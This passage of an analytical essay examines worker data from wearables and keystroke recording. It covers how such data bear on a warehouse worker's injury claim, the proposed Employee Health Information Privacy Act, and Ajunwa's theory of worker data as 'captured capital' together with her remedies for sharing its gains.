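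The record also has gaps. In *Development of an integrated fatigue measurement system for construction workers*, 27.5 percent of participants did not wear their smartwatches to bed, mostly because the watches were uncomfortable or needed charging. An analyst who treated Dana's missing nights as sleepless ones would be making up evidence. The waist sensor can record how far and how fast she bends, but not how much the box weighs or whether she is in pain. Someone also has to decide which bends count as risky, and Ajunwa and colleagues note that vendors can lawfully conceal their data and the algorithms they use to interpret it.

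The employer can probably get this data through its vendor, and the insurer can ask the employer for it, but Dana may have to wait for discovery, the stage of a legal dispute in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Workers' Compensation Watch says that wearable data should in theory be discoverable in Nebraska claims, but that an outside vendor may not readily hand it over. If Dana gets only a summary prepared for the insurer, she can't check whether it left out bends that support her claim.

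The blog's author takes some comfort from a carpal tunnel case in which the employer's doctor relied on statistical studies. The judge was troubled that this evidence ignored the client's specific duties, and the client won. The case is less reassuring for Dana, because the log from the wearable on her waist is specific to her, and a judge who distrusts general statistics might trust it too much.

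The data could also show that the employer should have prevented the injury. If the sensor had flagged the same low shelf for months, the warehouse had good reason to raise it. Workers like Dana usually couldn't sue their employer for negligence, but a federal safety inspector might use the log as evidence that the employer knew about the hazard. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against keeping the log, but without it the warehouse would lose the best evidence that the shelf needs fixing.

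### The case for sensors

In its October 2025 report, ITIF begins its case for sensors with the toll of workplace injuries. The federal safety agency recorded 18,312 machinery-related injuries between January 2015 and December 2023, about 21 percent of the severe injuries it tracked, and the rate hardly changed. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, put the cost of American workplace injuries and illnesses in 2023 at $176.5 billion. ITIF says sensors can warn workers whose limbs or clothing come too close to moving machinery and flag risky movements before they cause an injury. Other wearables detect heat stress or a fall by someone working alone.

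These figures show that the problem is large, but not how much of it sensors would solve. For strains like Dana's, ITIF cites the council's praise for Amazon's ErgoPick software and for wearable sensors at the utility Pacific Gas & Electric. A stronger test would compare injuries among similar workers with and without the devices. The opposing evidence is no better. Workers' Compensation Watch notes that Amazon monitors its warehouse workers intensively, yet its warehouses, according to Washington State's labor department, have a much higher injury rate than comparable ones. That might reflect the pace of work more than the monitoring, although Amazon uses monitoring to maintain the pace. In another post, Workers' Compensation Watch refers to two studies suggesting that exoskeletons could cause more injuries, and more severe ones.

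Research on the harms of biometric monitoring is scattered across disciplines and industries, so the total harm is hard to estimate. *Wearable Biosensors in the Workplace* lists privacy, commercial use of the data and incidental health findings among the concerns. For example, data collected to measure fatigue might reveal an irregular heartbeat. That discovery could save the worker's life, but the worker could lose their job if the employer learns of it first.

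ITIF and Ajunwa disagree less than their language suggests. ITIF accepts that tracking workers off duty crosses into surveillance, and wants the law to regulate how employers use a technology instead of banning it. Dana's case shows a difficulty with that approach, because data collected for one purpose can later be used for another. The warehouse may have bought the sensor in good faith to prevent injuries, and the insurer may ask for the log two years later to contest an injury claim. A rule about use would have to apply to the insurer too. Better design could avoid some of the conflict. The sensor can buzz to warn Dana without anyone storing her name, and a manager can find a badly placed shelf from pooled records.

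### The Employee Health Information Privacy Act

The EHIPA, which Ajunwa and colleagues proposed in 2017, takes a different approach from ITIF's. It would have four main provisions:

- Health information from any program or device connected to a person's employment, including wellness programs run by outside companies, would count as protected information under existing health privacy laws such as HIPAA.
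- Strong rules would govern what employers and vendors can access from fitness devices distributed through wellness programs.
- Nobody could sell those data without the employee's permission.
- The employee could have the record destroyed on request once the job ended.

The first provision would cover both of Dana's devices if a record of bends counts as health information. As the 2017 article words them, the other three concern fitness devices in wellness programs, which would include her wristband but perhaps not her waist sensor. In 2020, Ajunwa described the ban on sales to Congress more broadly, as covering "data collected from workers". A statute would need the broader wording, because an employer could otherwise escape the limits by issuing the same device through its safety department. The article also doesn't specify what the "strong rules" on access would be.

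Existing state law would not provide the same protection. The Illinois and Texas statutes on biometric information, which Argento and colleagues mention, mainly protect identifiers such as fingerprints and face scans, and do little to protect heart rate data. California's consumer privacy statute comes closer because it includes a limited right to deletion.

HIPAA would be an awkward foundation for the EHIPA. HIPAA lets health care providers and insurers disclose records without the patient's authorization where workers' compensation law calls for them. If the EHIPA only placed wearable data under HIPAA, it could stop Dana's employer from browsing her sleep records when she had no claim pending, but the insurer could still obtain them after she filed one. The act would also need to create a right to sue, which HIPAA lacks. To address Ajunwa's example of the sleep data, it would have to limit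 insurers' demands to records that bear on the injury and require that the worker receive the same records at the same time.

The right to deletion is easier to use than most privacy rights because a former employee can use it without fearing for the job. It would need exceptions, though. Federal safety rules require employers to keep certain medical and exposure records for at least thirty years, partly because some occupational diseases appear long after the exposure. Dana might also regret deleting a log that she later needed to prove her claim, and an insurer could fairly object if she deleted one during a dispute.

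The rule on sales is harder to defend because it depends on the employee's permission, and the same article rejects consent as a safeguard in the EPPA. Dana would be no freer to refuse a form allowing the sale of her sleep data than one allowing the company to track her phone. Selling data is less central to the job than monitoring, but an employer that stands to make money from a sale still has a reason to insist on permission. Nothing in the proposal as described stops it from making that permission a condition of the job or of a lower health premium.

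The two proposals would be consistent if the EHIPA banned such conditions and let workers revoke any permission they gave. They would be even more compatible if an employer could ask for permission only after the worker had left, when the proposal already lets the worker demand deletion. Dana could then sell her data or have them destroyed without risking dismissal for either choice.

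## Worker data as captured capital

The EHIPA would let Dana refuse a sale of her sleep data, but it would give her no share of what the warehouse gains from its own use of the data. In *AI and Captured Capital*, Ajunwa (2025) assumes that employers will go on collecting workplace data and asks how firms and workers should divide control of it and the profit from it. The paper leaves aside privacy and discrimination, which she covered in earlier work.

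### What makes the data captured, and what makes them capital

Ajunwa introduced the term "captured capital" in *The Quantified Worker* for data "siphoned from workers both knowingly and unknowingly as part of the employment bargain". The data are captured because the firm obtains them through coercion, and they are capital because the firm can profit from them in two ways. It can use them to raise productivity or automate jobs, which Ajunwa calls their inherent value. It can also sell them, usually in aggregate, to data brokers, which gives them exchange value.

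In April 2026, for example, Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens to train AI agents. According to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), a compilation of press reports, the company said its models needed real examples of how people use computers. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told an employee that nobody could opt out on a work laptop.

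More than 1,500 workers had signed a petition against the program by early June. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to thirty minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later in June, it suspended the program after an engineer found that people across the company could open the recordings, which included private conversations. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the program was still suspended in September and that Meta would make participation optional if it resumed. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

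This case fits Ajunwa's definition better than several of her own examples. One is the Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labeling toxic text for ChatGPT. They had been hired to produce those labels, so their complaint is mainly about wages. She also cites the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, which researchers used to train language software. A federal investigation made the emails available, and Enron made no money from them. In 2018 Amazon patented a wristband that tracks workers' movements, and Ajunwa infers that such devices are meant to train robots. Her main support is that Amazon later introduced humanoid robots in its warehouses, but that doesn't show that wristband data trained them.

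Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know*, reports newer evidence that worker data leave the workplace. An investigation by three universities into common monitoring programs found that some had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it. Bussewitz doesn't say who paid whom. If the software vendors keep the money, a law that made only employers share their profits would not cover that money.

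### The case for ownership or control

Ajunwa's first argument for ownership comes from John Locke, who held that people acquire property by mixing their labor with things nobody owns. Workers write the emails and pose for the body scanner, so under his theory the resulting data would belong to them even if the employer bought the equipment. But she concludes that Locke's theory is not enough. Colonizers used it to dispossess native peoples, whose labor they did not count. Applying it would also require measuring what each worker had created, which could divide workers and would misdescribe data that many people produce together.

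Locke poses a more direct problem, which Ajunwa does not raise. He wrote that "the turfs my servant has cut" become the master's property, so his theory gives the product of hired labor to the employer. An employer could claim ownership of a worker's keystroke log on the same grounds.

California's privacy statutes give workers the right to stop an employer from selling their personal data, and Ajunwa argues that this right implies some ownership of the data. However, it does not entitle workers to the proceeds of a sale. It also would not stop a program like Meta's, because a company can train its own model on its employees' keystrokes without selling them.

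Her third argument concerns control. The law professor Jack Balkin popularized the idea that companies holding people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty like those a doctor owes a patient. Matthew Bodie has proposed extending this to employers. Workers could then keep some control over their data without having to prove they own it. But it is difficult to decide what loyalty requires. An employer that uses a worker's records to build their replacement is hardly acting in the worker's interest, so a strict duty would come close to banning the practice. A looser duty might allow anything with a plausible business reason.

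### The work-for-hire objection

Under the work-for-hire doctrine, copyright law makes the employer the author of anything an employee prepares within the scope of the job, unless they agree otherwise. Patent law has a similar rule, the implied duty to assign. Courts tend to find that an employee hired to solve a problem must hand over the patent on an invention that solves it. An employer could argue from these rules that it owns workplace data too.

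Ajunwa replies that both doctrines cover finished products, while worker data are part of the production process. This argument fits Meta's recordings fairly well, since mouse movements would not ordinarily be considered works of authorship, but it fits emails, slide decks and customer service scripts poorly. These are also useful for training AI, and copyright can protect them as works in their own right, even if the employee wrote them while producing something else.

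The distinction doesn't hold for patents. The federal patent statute expressly covers processes, and in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), which Ajunwa cites, the Supreme Court held that a process for curing rubber could qualify for a patent. Trade secret law can also protect methods.

Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that the employer does not own the data through copyright or patent law, not that the worker owns them. The employer still has the recordings and can use the employment contract to secure the right to use them. Ajunwa needs a separate reason to give workers a claim, and she looks for one in corporate law, where some theorists hold that employees who contribute resources to a firm should have a say in running it.

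### What one worker's data are worth

Ajunwa leaves open how to calculate a worker's share. She notes that American law mostly values property individually, while worker data may be worth most in aggregate.

Suppose that a hundred call center agents do the same job, and that their employer needs the call records of any sixty of them to build an AI system worth $1 million. One agent's records are worth nothing alone, and they add nothing to the other ninety-nine sets, because the system works without them. If the employer negotiates with the agents one by one, it can truthfully tell each of them that it doesn't need their data. But if forty-one agents refuse together, only fifty-nine sets remain and the whole $1 million is lost.

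The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to divide the money. Each agent's share is the average of what that agent adds across every possible order of joining. Only the sixtieth to join adds anything, and each agent has a one in a hundred chance of being sixtieth, so each share is $10,000. In practice, some agents' records would be better than others', and the employer would probably know far more than the agents about how many records it needed. The two sides would also have to agree on how much of the million came from the data and how much from the engineers and computers.

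Token Runner relays a *60 Minutes* report that professionals who write tasks and grade answers for AI companies typically earn $20 to $200 an hour. These rates are only a rough guide to the price of worker data, because they are pay for time and don't measure what a model gains from the professionals' expertise.

### Why individual ownership can backfire

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, studied how workers respond when they learn that their data can train AI. They recruited 1,039 full-time American workers through the survey platform Prolific and showed each a two-minute video about AI at work. Only one randomly chosen group saw a version explaining that firms can train such systems on records of what employees do.

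The informed group scored 35 percent higher on an index of unwillingness to share expertise with an employer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the index measured what people said they would do, and only one of its five items showed a statistically significant difference at the 5 percent level. When the researchers asked to use participants' survey answers to train a model, the informed group was only about 3 percent less willing.

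A version of the paper dated March 2026, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, has stronger results. In an experiment with 971 participants, 41 percent of the informed group turned down a real $10 bonus for the use of their past survey data, compared with 25 percent of the others. Those who refused were protecting survey answers, though, and might behave differently with an employer who could dismiss them.

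Withholding expertise may also be difficult in practice. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that people who work through an AI assistant might have to give up the assistant to keep their expertise from the employer.

Cullen and colleagues also built a model in which a firm and its workers bargain over wages in two periods. What workers reveal in the first period trains an AI system, which the firm can use in the second in place of any worker it fails to reach agreement with. Suppose each worker produces 100 and bargaining gives the worker half of what the firm would lose without them. Without AI, the wage is 50. If the AI can produce 60 in the worker's place, the firm would lose only 40, so the wage falls to 20. Workers who foresee this have a reason to hide what they know. Hiding it lowers output in the first period and makes the AI worse, and if hiding is easy enough,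 even the firm can end up worse off than without AI.

The table applies the model's formulas to these illustrative numbers, assuming the workers are equally skilled, their data are interchangeable and they hide nothing.

| Who controls the data | Second-period wage if the AI can produce 60 | Second-period wage if the AI can produce 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no surveillance or AI | 50 | 50 |
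| The firm | 20 | 0 |
| Each worker individually | 20 | 0 |
| The workers collectively | 50 | 60 |

When workers individually own their data, they have no reason to hide their knowledge, because the firm has to bargain for the data. But if one worker refuses to sell, the firm can still train the same AI system on a colleague's records. Each sale therefore weakens the other workers' bargaining position. Collective ownership avoids this because a refusal withholds everyone's data.

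The proof that individual ownership leaves every worker worse off than having no AI assumes at least three identical workers with perfectly interchangeable data. A specialist with rare knowledge could do much better alone, but many office and call center jobs look more like the case in the proof. The model also assumes that a union has no internal conflicts, though the researchers acknowledge that high- and low-skilled workers might disagree over how to split the money. Workers prefer individual ownership even though it is riskier. In the 2025 draft, support for it among the informed group is 64 percent in a chart and about 70 percent in the text, compared with 46 percent for collective ownership.

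### Ajunwa's three remedies

Ajunwa's first remedy treats data as stake capital, a resource that workers have contributed to the firm and that entitles them to a say in its use. Workers at each firm would elect a data council to bargain over what data the employer collects and how it uses them. This avoids having to decide who owns each record. It isn't clear whether the remedy would also pay workers. In the essay's abstract, Ajunwa promises them a portion of the gains from automation, but her detailed proposal is mostly about governance. In a comment under Jotwell's review of the essay, she says her central argument is that workers should share in the profits.

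She accepts the criticism that corporate leaders have little incentive to protect workers beyond what serves shareholders, and she worries that councils might take quick payments without understanding the long-term consequences. American labor law also forbids employers to dominate organizations that deal with them over working conditions, so a council that management set up and controlled could be illegal. A council confined to one firm would achieve little by refusing if a software vendor could train the same system on data from a competitor's call center.

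The second remedy, licensing by sector, handles that problem better. Unions would negotiate the terms on which firms could use the data of everyone in an occupation. Ajunwa's model is the January 2024 agreement between the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Replica Studios, an AI voice company. The agreement set minimum pay for recording sessions, with additional payments based on how many lines a project used. Performers could keep their voices out of new works, and developers needed written consent to use older recordings.

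An actor's voice is easier to license than a clerk's keystrokes because it is recognizable and a customer may want that particular voice. Actors also have a strong union, while only about 6 percent of US private-sector workers belong to a union. Ajunwa concedes that licensing depends on existing unions taking up the work, and that few unions operate across borders. Unions can also win limits that don't involve selling anything. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites the Writers Guild's 2023 agreement, under which studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay and can't require writers to use AI.

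The third remedy is a guaranteed income for displaced workers worldwide. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, would ask its member countries to tax companies that plan to automate. The money would go into a fund, perhaps run jointly by the ILO and the World Bank. The ILO would also run pilots to help set each country's minimum income. Ajunwa compares the fund to an international vaccine fund that borrows against long-term pledges from governments.

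The plan's main advantage is that nobody would have to price an individual's data. However, the ILO can't levy taxes, and each government would have a reason to let others tax first. "Planning to automate" is also a poor basis for a tax, since almost any new software automates something and a company can avoid announcing its plans. The abstract describes a narrower levy on firms that use workers' data to automate. This fits the theory of captured capital better, but a company could avoid the levy by buying a model trained on data from other companies' workers. Ajunwa calls the guaranteed income her most ambitious proposal and admits that an international version might seem far-fetched.

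### Dubal's case for bans

According to Jotwell, Veena Dubal argues in *Data Laws at Work* that even the European Union's data rights do too little for workers. Individuals lack the independence to exercise those rights, and systems that rate workers by comparing them with each other are hard for one person to challenge. Dubal proposes mandatory disclosure, impact assessments and independent audits, along with outright bans on algorithmic decisions about wages, discipline and termination.

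Dubal and Ajunwa mostly address different harms. A ban on automated dismissal would not stop a company from recording its staff to train an AI agent, and a share of the profits would not help someone unfairly dismissed by software. Their approaches conflict only where Ajunwa would let workers sell something that Dubal would put off limits. On that point, Dubal is closer to the EPPA than Ajunwa's own later essay is. The law could combine the two approaches by first prohibiting the most harmful monitoring and then letting workers bargain collectively over the rest.

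A ban on using work data to train AI would go further than the bans Jotwell describes. In Cullen and colleagues' model, banning the surveillance behind such training restores the wage of 50 but gives up the chance of 60. Such a ban would suit workers who doubt they could ever organize well enough to get 60.

### How soon automation will displace workers

In 2020 Ajunwa predicted that automation would not fully replace human workers for many decades. By 2025 she was writing that the data employers collect "will necessarily displace workers". The statements are compatible, because automation can eliminate many jobs long before it eliminates all of them, but her emphasis has changed a great deal.

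Some of her evidence that workers are being displaced is poor. She cites a February 2023 survey of 1,000 business leaders by ResumeBuilder.com, in which 49 percent said their companies used ChatGPT and 48 percent of those said it had already replaced workers. ChatGPT had been out for less than three months then, so it is hard to believe that about a quarter of the companies had replaced anyone with it.

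The evidence from 2026 shows employers' intentions more clearly than the effects of worker data. Token Runner quotes a memo in which Bosworth described a future where Meta's agents "primarily do the work" while its staff direct and review them. Two days after the recording began, Meta announced that it would cut about 10 percent of its workforce, which is too soon for the recordings to have caused the cuts. The clearest documented effect of captured expertise appears in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, which describes an assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer support workers. The assistant spread their habits among more than 5,000 colleagues. This made the best workers' skills less scarce, but it does not show that anyone lost a job.

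For work done at a computer, "many decades" now looks much too long. The timing matters for Ajunwa's remedies because workers have the most bargaining power before the firm has trained its model. Once the firm has what it needs from their records, workers have less to trade for a share of the gains, even with a new council or license. A guaranteed income could still help people whose employers had finished training before any bargaining began.
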